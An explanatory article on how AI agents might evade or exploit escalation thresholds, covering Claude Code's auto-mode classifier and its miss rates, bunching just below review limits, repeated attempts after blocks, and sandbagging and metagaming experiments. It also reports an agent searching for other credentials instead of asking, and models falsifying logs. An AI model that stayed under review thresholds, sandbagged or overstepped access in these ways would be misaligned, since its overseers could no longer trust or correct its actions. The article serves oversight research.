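# How capable AI systems can evade or exploit escalation thresholds

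## How an escalation threshold decides what a human sees

An escalation threshold is the level of a score, amount or count at which an automated system's action must wait for a person to review it. Actions on the permitted side of the threshold go ahead. Banks have long handled card payments this way. Software scores each payment for fraud, and staff review only the high-scoring ones. The same arrangement now applies to many AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can run commands, change files, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. An agent can take hundreds of these actions in an afternoon, more than anyone will read carefully, so the overseer needs a rule for which ones reach a person.

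An escalation threshold can let a harmful action through (a miss) or hold a harmless one for human review (a false alarm). A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, which take up people's time and attention. Capable agents make the problem harder because they may be able to predict how the threshold will treat an action and act accordingly.

A tripwire is similar to an escalation threshold, but crossing it stops or restricts the system instead of only triggering a review. The term's use in AI safety goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which described tripwires as diagnostic checks that shut a system down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. Policy writers later gave the word a second meaning. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a capability that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards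 in place. One example is the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon.

### From the action to the answer

The escalation path is the route from a flagged action to a human decision and back to the system. It starts with deciding what counts as one action, a choice that is easy to overlook. The unit might be a single command, a payment, or an entire task. If an agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, it makes two tool calls, and each may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated check that covers what such a script does and treats a chain of joined commands as one action.

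Each unit then gets a risk score. For a payment, the score can be the amount. It can also be a probability from a trained classifier, or a yes or no from a language model with the overseer's policy in its prompt. In the language model's case, nobody writes down a numerical threshold, and an instruction such as "when in doubt, block" serves the same purpose.

Actions over the threshold join a queue, where reviewer capacity matters. This is the number of requests a person can review in a given period before their accuracy falls. The reviewer usually works from a short display of the action, with less context than the agent had. The decision then goes back to the system. A refusal can come with a reason, in which case the agent may try something else. An approval can cover one action, or a single click can exempt all later actions of that kind from review.

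### What a review is worth

Where should the threshold sit? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the answer from two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's action is right. A right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_w$, and a review costs $c_l$ whatever its outcome, with $c_w$ the larger of the two. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Asking is cheaper when $c_l < (1-p)\,c_w$, which rearranges to

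$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong action has a loss of $c_w = 200$ and a review has a loss of $c_l = 10$, the threshold is $1 - 10/200 = 0.95$. When the agent has a 97% chance of being right, the expected loss from error is 6, which is less than the 10 for a review, so it should go ahead. At 90%, the expected loss from error is 20, so it should ask. If the risk score is the probability of being wrong, the same threshold is 0.05.

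The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, which differs a great deal between actions. If a bad edit to a draft costs 20 to fix, the threshold for edits is 0.5, while for a deletion that could cost 100,000 it is 0.9999. A single probability threshold for a mixed stream of actions will therefore be wrong for most of them. The overseer can instead set a threshold for each class of action, or calculate the expected loss $(1-p)\,c_w$ of each action and hold those where it exceeds the cost of a review.

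The rule also needs an unbiased $p$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if the agent's estimate is too high by a constant $\mu$, the agent behaves as though the threshold were lower by $\mu$, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. With $\mu = 0.04$ in the example above, the agent gives an action with a true 92% chance of being right an estimate of 96% and goes ahead, at an expected cost of 16, when a review would have cost 10.

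The threshold also assumes that review always produces the right answer. If the reviewer catches only a share $h$ of wrong actions and never refuses a right one, the condition for asking becomes $p < 1 - c_l/(h\,c_w)$. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong actions lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate the threshold falls to 0.63. Weaker review therefore makes it rational to ask less often, even when the reviewer was added for safety.

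### The thresholds that language models use on their own

In many deployments the agent itself decides when to ask a human, with no separate software applying the rule. Every action it takes without asking is an implicit decision not to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds at which eight models from four families escalate.

The experiments used four main sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, on dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a robustness check. Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind (for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan), then made a prediction. In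 the second, it chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. The stated accuracy varied between cases, so the experimenters could plot escalation against accuracy and fit a line. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the fitted escalation rate is one half.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stay above one half even at perfect accuracy. The threshold was about 55% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for a much larger model in the same family, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. The thresholds did not track model size, and the two GPT-5 models differed by 38 points.

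These trials mentioned no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an overseer who leaves the decision to the model gets a rule that nobody chose. With the costs in the worked example, a model with a 53% threshold would usually go ahead at a 60% chance of being right. The expected cost of going ahead would be 80, while a review would cost 10.

Telling the models the costs helped somewhat. The prompt stated that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should have escalated whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the cost-minimising choice in 62.0% of trials with neither this statement nor extended reasoning, 63.9% with the statement alone, 61.9% with extended reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations raised its rate to 100% almost everywhere,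 including on the film data, which the training had left out.

That last result depended on a prompt that stated the accuracy, which the model had learned to copy into a formula. When the experimenters removed the statement, the model made up a figure, typically 75% to 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio its share of correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%. Agents at work seldom get a reliable figure for their own accuracy, and they don't supply a good one themselves. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the models escalated as if they were more accurate than they were. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

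A second test found errors in the opposite direction. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) described 106 workplace actions that an agent was about to take and had 30 model conditions (a model at a given reasoning setting) decide whether to proceed or hold. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. A company, AgentDock, created the benchmark and wrote its answer key. With labels from a panel of three raters, the rates become 41.1% and 0.36%, so the direction of the errors does not depend on AgentDock's key, but other findings do. For example, under AgentDock's key, models did 34.6 points worse on cases that resembled a famous failure but included evidence clearing the action than on the failures themselves. Under the raters' labels, that gap shrinks to about 4 points.

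The two studies probably disagree because they tested different tasks. In the first, a model judged its own prediction, and in the second, it reviewed a described action under a prompt that cast it as a gatekeeper. If so, a separate reviewing model may well be more cautious than an agent that monitors itself, but it would also raise many false alarms.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed system of this kind, with published error rates. In its manual setting, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands or edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of those prompts and describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning that people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. Auto mode, which launched on 24 March 2026 according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, hands most of the decisions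 to a second language model, the classifier.

At launch the software sorted actions into three tiers. The lowest held file reads, searches and other tools that cannot change anything, along with commands the user had approved in advance. (Auto mode suspends approvals broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.) The middle tier held edits to files inside the project, which went ahead unchecked because the user could inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and operations on files elsewhere on the machine.

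The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary. It works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. It uses the same input but reasons step by step to filter out false alarms. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

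| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage saves about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss. If a person had to review every held action, the first stage alone would be better only where preventing one dangerous action was worth more than about 780 reviews. The second stage therefore seems worthwhile for ordinary coding, but protecting a production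 database could easily justify more than 780 reviews. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

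*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a much worse miss rate, as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Serdar and Mertayak point out that the test's 128 prompts deliberately left the user's authorisation vague. The test therefore concentrates on a known weakness of the classifier, and the 81% should not be read as an estimate of its miss rate in everyday use.

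In Claude Code's auto mode, the escalation threshold is a count of blocked actions. After each block, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way, and Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms will rarely reach this threshold by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect twenty blocks. An agent that keeps pressing towards a harmful result could succeed before the user is consulted. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal are not independent, so this is only a rough indication of how often a harmful action could get through before the user hears of it.

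Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By then, it put the share of prompts that users approve at 97%. According to Anthropic's later documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default classifier, and Anthropic's servers can run the review. If the classifier or server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

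Other revisions concern the consent problem. The rules now distinguish hard blocks, which no approval can clear inside auto mode, from soft blocks, which the user can clear by describing the exact action. Anthropic explains that asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a branch's history, so the user must name that operation. Users can also write rules that always trigger a prompt for particular commands, and Anthropic notes that the surrounding software enforces permission rules regardless of the model's instructions.

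It is hard to tell how much the miss rate has fallen. The safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't measure the miss rate on real traffic. They also can't be compared with the earlier 17%, which came from a different kind of action.

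The launch version terminated an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. In the version Anthropic now documents, if such a run cannot prompt a person, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working, so crossing the threshold does not bring in a human.

### Four causes of unwanted action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may be overeager and exceed what the user authorised while trying to complete the task. In one incident from the company's log, an agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials instead of asking. Outsiders may hijack the agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier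 to mistakes and overeager behaviour, for which it had real examples, and wrote at launch that it did not see misaligned goals in practice.

Strategic evasion means choosing an action at least partly because of how it will be scored or reviewed. It can occur without the fourth cause, misalignment, and a misaligned model might act without taking the threshold into account. A hijacker who knows the threshold can plan around it and have a well-meaning agent carry out the plan. An overeager agent can also drift into evasion if, after a refusal, it looks for a version of the action that will pass so that it can fulfill the user's request.

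The cost rule has no place for this. Its proof averages over a distribution of cases, $f(p)$, which says how often the agent faces decisions of each degree of certainty:

$$C(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} c_l\, f(p)\,dp + \int_{\tau}^{1} (1-p)\,c_w\, f(p)\,dp.$$

The first term is the cost of reviews below the threshold $\tau$, and the second is the cost of errors above it. To find the best $\tau$, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju vary the threshold while holding $f$ fixed. That is reasonable for hotel bookings, because moving the threshold does not change the bookings. An agent that chooses its actions based on how they will be scored makes $f$ depend on $\tau$. It can also cause the estimated probability to differ from the true one, especially near the threshold. Applying a measured error rate to such an agent also assumes that the mix of actions stays fixed. The 17% was measured on 52 actions from agents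 trying to finish a user's task, and an agent that could predict the classifier's verdicts would submit a different mix.

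## Keeping an action just below a known threshold

If an agent wants to avoid review and can predict how each possible action will score, it will often choose one that scores slightly below the threshold. Economists have long seen taxpayers do the same, reporting income or revenue just below the level where a higher tax rate or closer inspection begins. They call this bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold.

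### The best size for an action

Suppose an action of size $x$ brings the system a benefit of $x$, and the system loses $L$ if the action crosses the threshold $T$. For an agent that spends money, $x$ could be an amount in euros and $L$ the value it loses through delay or refusal. If the score were exact, most systems would do best by choosing $T$ itself, because going one euro higher would gain one euro and lose $L$.

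Scores are usually noisy, so a system that aims exactly at the threshold will cross it about half the time. It does better to maximise

$$U(x) = x - L\,P(x + \varepsilon > T),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a slightly larger action gains its extra size but raises the expected loss at the rate $\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-T}{\sigma}\right)$, where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The two balance below the threshold at

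$$x^* = T - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

With $T = 100$, $L = 50$ and $\sigma = 2$, the best size is about 95.7. An action of that size crosses the threshold 1.6% of the time, which lowers its expected value by 0.8, to 94.9. A much larger action is almost certain to cross and is worth $x - 50$, so it is the better choice only above about 145. A system that would otherwise choose 110, 130 or 144 therefore chooses 95.7. One that needs only 80 is unaffected, and one that can get 200 accepts the review.

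| Noise $\sigma$ | Loss $L$ | Best size below the threshold | Crossing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 95.7 | 145 |
| 5 | 50 | 91.7 | 139 |
| 10 | 50 | 88.2 | 132 |
| 2 | 500 | 93.9 | 593 |
| 2 | 5 | none | any size |

A tenfold increase in the loss moves the best action size by less than two points, so harsher consequences mostly stop a system from crossing the threshold and do little to keep it further below. If the loss is small enough, the system has no reason to hold back. At $L = 5$ and $\sigma = 2$, for example, a larger action is always worth more to the system, even after accounting for review.

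The overseer can therefore counter this fairly easily by reviewing quickly and approving legitimate requests. An agent with an honest task then loses little by crossing the threshold. This doesn't help with an action that any reviewer would refuse, because the system would lose the whole benefit by submitting it for review. In the example, if reviewers refuse everything they see, the best size is about 95.1, and no larger action is worthwhile for the system. But if honest agents have stopped avoiding review, actions that still cluster below the threshold deserve more suspicion.

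### What the system must know, control and want

The calculation assumes that the system knows the threshold $T$. Uncertainty about $T$ acts like extra noise. If the system's estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.2$, and the best size falls to about 88. Refusals can reduce that uncertainty. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, reports every block to the agent, so the agent learns whether each attempt crossed the threshold.

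The system must also be able to control its score, which is easy when the score is the amount of a payment but harder when a language model judges the action or the score is a total over many test questions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers told small language models to underperform on multiple-choice questions. A model that recognised the right answers and avoided them would have scored below chance, but no model did so significantly in any of the 12 combinations tested. Llama-3-8B mostly favoured particular answer positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. That lowers a score without giving much control over it. The paper also cites earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed on dangerous topics while keeping their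 general performance, so the limits of small models are a poor guide to those of large ones.

Finally, the system must have a goal that requires more than the threshold allows. An agent booking a €60 train ticket has no reason to evade a €100 limit. Most actions in most deployments are probably like this, so evasive ones can be hard to see in a total.

Oversight can be working even when actions bunch just below a threshold. If a €100 limit leads an agent to spend €95 instead of €140, and the overseer cares about the amount spent, the limit has worked. Bunching becomes a problem when the agent lowers the score without reducing the harm. In the earlier example, a wrong action costs 200 and a review costs 10. Suppose that 100 ordinary actions a week score just under the 5% threshold and that 5 of them are harmful. If 20 more harmful actions are disguised to score in the same range, the harmful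 share rises from 5% to 25 in 120, or about 21%. The expected cost of letting each action through is then about 42, although the scores look the same as before.

### Measuring bunching: Spanish firms and the tax inspectors

An overseer who suspects bunching must estimate how many cases would have fallen near the threshold if nobody were responding to it. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) traces the method to 2010 work by Emmanuel Saez on kinks, where the marginal tax rate changes, and to a 2013 paper by Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem on notches, where crossing a threshold brings a sudden loss, as crossing an escalation threshold does.

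*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studies a notch that is unusually similar to an escalation threshold. Since 1995, Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit has monitored firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Firms on either side of the line face the same tax rates, reporting duties and automated checks. The only difference is that firms above it get closer human attention, because the unit has more auditors per firm, with better qualifications on average, to follow up on the results of those checks.

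The data covered 285,570 firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million in the years 1995 to 2007. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez counted the firms in narrow bands of revenue and fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the counts, leaving out an interval around €6 million. The curve across that interval is their estimate of what would have happened without the unit. If $F_j$ is the actual number of firms in band $j$ and $\hat F_j$ the number on the curve, the surplus below the threshold is

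$$\hat B = \sum_{j\,\le\,T} \left(F_j - \hat F_j\right),$$

summed from the lower edge of the interval. They put that edge at €5.7 million, where the falling counts begin to rise. The upper edge follows from the fact that firms that moved down must have come from somewhere. They widened the interval until the shortage of firms above the threshold roughly equalled the surplus below it, which happened at €6.53 million.

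Dividing the surplus by the average height of the curve converts it to euros. For example, if the curve had 100 firms in every €10,000 band of revenue, a surplus of 940 firms would fill 9.4 bands, or €94,000. The actual estimate is also €94,000, with a standard error of €5,000, which means that firms in the affected range reported about 1.6% less revenue on average.

That average includes firms that did not respond. Many reported revenue just above €6 million, where a firm could in theory have gained by reporting slightly less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez assumed that doing so was too costly for those firms, and corrected the average for their share. They found that a firm that did respond cut its reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. The uncorrected average of €94,000 is about a third of the lower figure, which implies that about two thirds of the firms with a reason to report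 less did not. So a cluster can be obvious on a chart even when most of those with an incentive to join it have not.

Other policies that depend on firm size don't seem to explain the cluster. Spanish firms with revenue below a certain limit, which rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period, paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the study found no bunching at that limit. Firms apparently cared more about the auditors than about the tax rate.

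The response was also larger where auditors could find more. It was €110,000 to €150,000 in sectors that sell less than 10% of their output to final consumers, such as metal manufacturing, and €60,000 to €70,000 in retail and in restaurants and hotels. Business customers keep invoices to claim tax credits, so an auditor can check the seller's records against the buyer's, while few diners keep their receipts. In the model, effective review raises $L$. Strong bunching may therefore well indicate that the review behind a threshold is effective, and it is not a sign that the review is weak.

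Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined whether these firms did less business or only reported less. If the firms had simply cut production, both materials and wages should have risen as a share of revenue at the threshold. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply. This rules out a cut in production alone and suggests that firms under the threshold were overstating their material costs as well as understating revenue. Bunching through misreporting is the more worrying kind for an overseer of AI agents, and it is a reason to take the score from records the agent doesn't write, such as the amount a payment system charged, rather than from the agent's own description.

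The size of a response is much less certain than its existence. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) argues that a cluster is compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold, but that measuring the response requires strong assumptions about that unseen distribution. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) similarly argues that, within the interval where people's incomes bunch, the data cannot show what shape the distribution would have had without the threshold. The polynomial therefore supplies an assumed shape for that interval.

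Moving the threshold is a more convincing check. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) examines a Chinese health insurance scheme with a ceiling on the expenses it reimburses. In 2011 the ceiling was 600 RMB, and the distribution of members' expenses had a spike at that amount. In 2012 the ceiling was 800 RMB, and the spike was at 800, with none at 600. A second scheme with much higher ceilings showed no spike at either amount. An overseer could similarly change an escalation threshold and check whether a spike in an agent's risk scores moves with it. This requires a log of numerical scores, which a classifier that outputs only yes or no doesn't produce.

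### The secret thresholds of a Danish bank

*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) used bunching to test whether money launderers had discovered a bank's alert thresholds. Banks set these thresholds themselves and keep them confidential, but employees have helped launderers before and could leak the thresholds. The study used 2019 transactions from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The data included roughly 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, and each type had its own threshold.

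The method resembles the Spanish one but uses the logarithm of each amount. The researchers added the surplus below the threshold to the shortage above it and expressed the sum as a share of all transactions. They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted a result as evidence of evasion only if at least 95% of the estimates were above zero.

To measure how much evasion the test would catch, they added some to simulated data. When the simulated launderers restructured 0.5% of transactions to stay under the threshold, every version of the test detected it. At 0.1%, two of the three versions detected it in the larger dataset and none did in the smaller one. No version detected any evasion in the real transactions.

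The estimates from real data give some reason to doubt that sensitivity, though. For the smaller dataset they were −0.97% and −3.22%, depending on how far above the threshold the researchers looked, compared with −0.06% and −0.46% for simulated data without evasion. The real transactions evidently departed further from the fitted curve than the simulated ones, in the direction that would hide evasion. Planting evasion in 0.5% of the simulated transactions had raised the estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so an error in the curve as large as the one in the real data could have hidden that much evasion. For the larger dataset, one version gave an estimate of +0.12% with a lower limit of −0.01%, narrowly missing the criterion.

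The bank later retired one of the thresholds, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been staying below it, the distribution of transaction amounts should have changed after it was removed. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under the threshold with the same month a year later and found no significant difference ($p = 0.26$), nor did they find one using two months of data. Longer periods did differ, but they overlapped with Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, which the researchers consider the more likely cause. The test is also not very sensitive. With about 4,200 transactions a month, the average for 2019, it would reach significance only if the two distributions differed by about 3 percentage points at some amount, so evasion in 0.5% of transactions would probably go undetected.

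The study is evidence that there was no large cluster just under Spar Nord's thresholds. It can't show that launderers were absent, and Jensen and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the bank's controls were effective. Launderers who did not know the thresholds might have kept their transactions far below any plausible level, in a range this method does not cover. Those who did know them had less to gain from staying just below them than the Spanish firms did, because Spar Nord has other rules that can flag smaller transactions. Bunching appeared below the public thresholds but not the secret ones, which fits the idea that knowledge matters, but the settings differ in too many other ways to prove it.

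### Language models and a stated score limit

The closest experiments with language models test for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. In several of these, researchers told a model about a tripwire on its test score and then checked whether the score dropped.

Apollo Research ran an early version of this test in 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), one test gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo also ran a version that gave the model no goal. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities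 of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 sandbagged in the original setting, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so to be helpful, a goal it had from training rather than from the prompt.

Tice and colleagues adapted the version without a goal for Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. The system prompt encouraged the model to do its best. While looking through files for the test, the model read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and then answered one school-level maths question. In the control condition, the note said this would happen if the model did poorly. Over 30 questions, the model scored 66.6% with the first note. The paper's figures imply a score of no more than about 93% in the control.

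The sample of 30 is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. But the score of 66.6% was far above the limit, which the model gave as 5% in its reasoning for one of its wrong answers. The model responded to the threshold but did not stay below it, so on this task it lacked the control over its score assumed in the model of bunching. Control was difficult because each run contained a single question, so the model could not plan its total.

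That study mainly aimed to detect sandbagging. The researchers added random noise to a model's internal weights, in steps of increasing strength, and looked for any version that did better than the original. Noise should only damage an honest model, but it may disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it destroys the skill. For Mistral Large, the best noisy version scored 1.515 times the original under the incentive to fail and 1.075 times in the control, and two noisy versions got all 30 questions right. The control matters because picking the best of many noisy versions inflates the ratio somewhat even for an honest model. This was the only case in the study where a model underperformed without being instructed or specially trained to, and the researchers say that harder tasks may show a weaker pattern.

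A different check comes from clinical psychology. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at chance, so a score significantly below chance indicates that they do know them. This check catches only crude sandbagging, because a model aiming just under a 50% limit on a four-option test would score well above the 25% expected by chance.

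OpenAI and Apollo used the test without a goal in 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. A follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traces how o3's behaviour changed during training. In the test, the model learned that a high score would lead developers to remove the capability and withhold deployment. It took misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples after the stage of training that builds problem-solving ability, and in 10.8% in the version OpenAI deployed after safety training. Reasoning about how the test was graded or overseen, which the researchers call metagaming, rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples.

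The researchers also reversed the threshold, so that scoring below it would block deployment. Over the first stage of training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated when given the original version, but not when given the reversed one. This comparison covers only the model's written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about scores. It does show that mentioning a test, a threshold and deployment was not enough to cause the increase.

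Another OpenAI test involves the kind of misreporting that the Spanish firms seem to have practised. The prompt pushes an agent hard towards a goal. The agent has to record measurements, some of them above a required limit, and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Falsification fell from 95.2% of samples after the first stage of training to 0.7% in the deployed model, and visible metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight.

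Results for newer models are mixed and less detailed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running summary of its evaluations, records strategic underperformance in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, it records low rates of sandbagging, similar to those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Its May 2026 entry on Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo also tested for sandbagging, reports the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising tests as tests) that Apollo had seen. A model that recognises a sandbagging test may behave well because of that, so a low sandbagging rate may be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

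### Do the prompts suggest the behaviour?

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, object that in many of these experiments, researchers prompt the behaviour they report. In the study that brought the word sandbagging into use, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The control group was instructed to answer correctly, so the comparison cannot separate strategic underperformance from the ordinary tendency to follow instructions, which would worry a regulator much less. Summerfield and colleagues add that much of the impression of scheming comes from the sinister setting. Nobody would call a model a schemer because it had orders to recommend one dessert, read that another was better, and might waver between the two.

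Some recent experiments are open to this objection. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the prompt threatens the model with deletion if it shows dangerous knowledge, suggests answering incorrectly to avoid this, and supplies an incorrect answer. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model loses capabilities if it scores above a ceiling, but the system prompt tells it to underperform covertly. That is reasonable for exposing models known to have a bad propensity, which is the paper's purpose. Low scores under such prompts show that a model can sandbag, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

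The tests without a goal partly answer the objection. The prompt for Mistral Large asked for maximum performance, so a model that was only following instructions should have tried its best. Reversing the threshold also keeps most of the threatening context and changes only which scores are dangerous. If the context alone caused the underperformance, the model should have underperformed in both versions.

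Reversing the threshold doesn't show why a model underperforms. The model may prefer to be deployed, it may believe that its user wants it deployed and regard a low score as help, or it may read the note as a hint about what the test expects. All three explanations predict that the model will underperform under the original note but not under the reversed one. Researchers could distinguish them by varying the consequence while keeping the threshold, or by making the user's wishes unmistakable without changing the consequence. OpenAI says that o3's behaviour persisted through many variations of the prompt and seems at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or capability. This evidence suggests that some models adjust their performance to a stated threshold without being told to, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that they have a stable desire to be deployed.

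The motive matters to an overseer because a model that misunderstood its user may need only a clearer instruction, while one with a preference of its own would probably look for other ways to act on it. The objection is much weaker when an agent has been hijacked, because an attacker can plant the suggestion that a fair experiment must leave out. In that case, only the agent's ability to stay below a threshold matters.

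The behaviour is probably still rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down, and a model can reason about oversight without evading it.

### Staying below without a plan

A system can end up just under a threshold without representing the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the sizes of its actions vary around an average with a standard deviation of 2, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. If the average starts at 80, training raises it because larger actions get more reward. Near the threshold, penalties become common enough to cancel that gain, and the average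 settles at about 94.4, close to the planner's 95.7.

Learned habits and deliberate plans lead to different actions if training starts above the threshold. When the average action is 110, a slightly smaller action gives up some benefit and is still almost certain to cross the threshold, so training pushes the average higher. A planner that could go no higher than 130 would choose 95.7 because it is better. Training by small steps may never find that option.

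*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) relies on the same distinction. It uses models trained to underperform unless a password appears, and treats them as an imperfect stand-in for models that reason their way to underperformance. The trained models underperform out of habit, so their written reasoning contains no intention for a monitor to find.

Training may select for plans as well. OpenAI found that the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during early training, although that training included no alignment tests. Apollo reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking, meaning behaviour aimed at whatever the model believes its grader rewards. OpenAI also says that oversight could add to the pressure, because developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then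 train models until they pass, which leaves undetected misbehaviour in place.

Changing the threshold helps to distinguish planning from trained habit. A system that reads the threshold and plans around it can adjust at once, while one acting from habit stays at the old level until it is trained further. Developers can address such habits by changing how they train the model. OpenAI warns that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning may teach it to avoid detection. The same risk arises if developers penalise a model in training using the classifier that will later decide which of its actions are sent to a person.

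## Dividing one large action into many small ones

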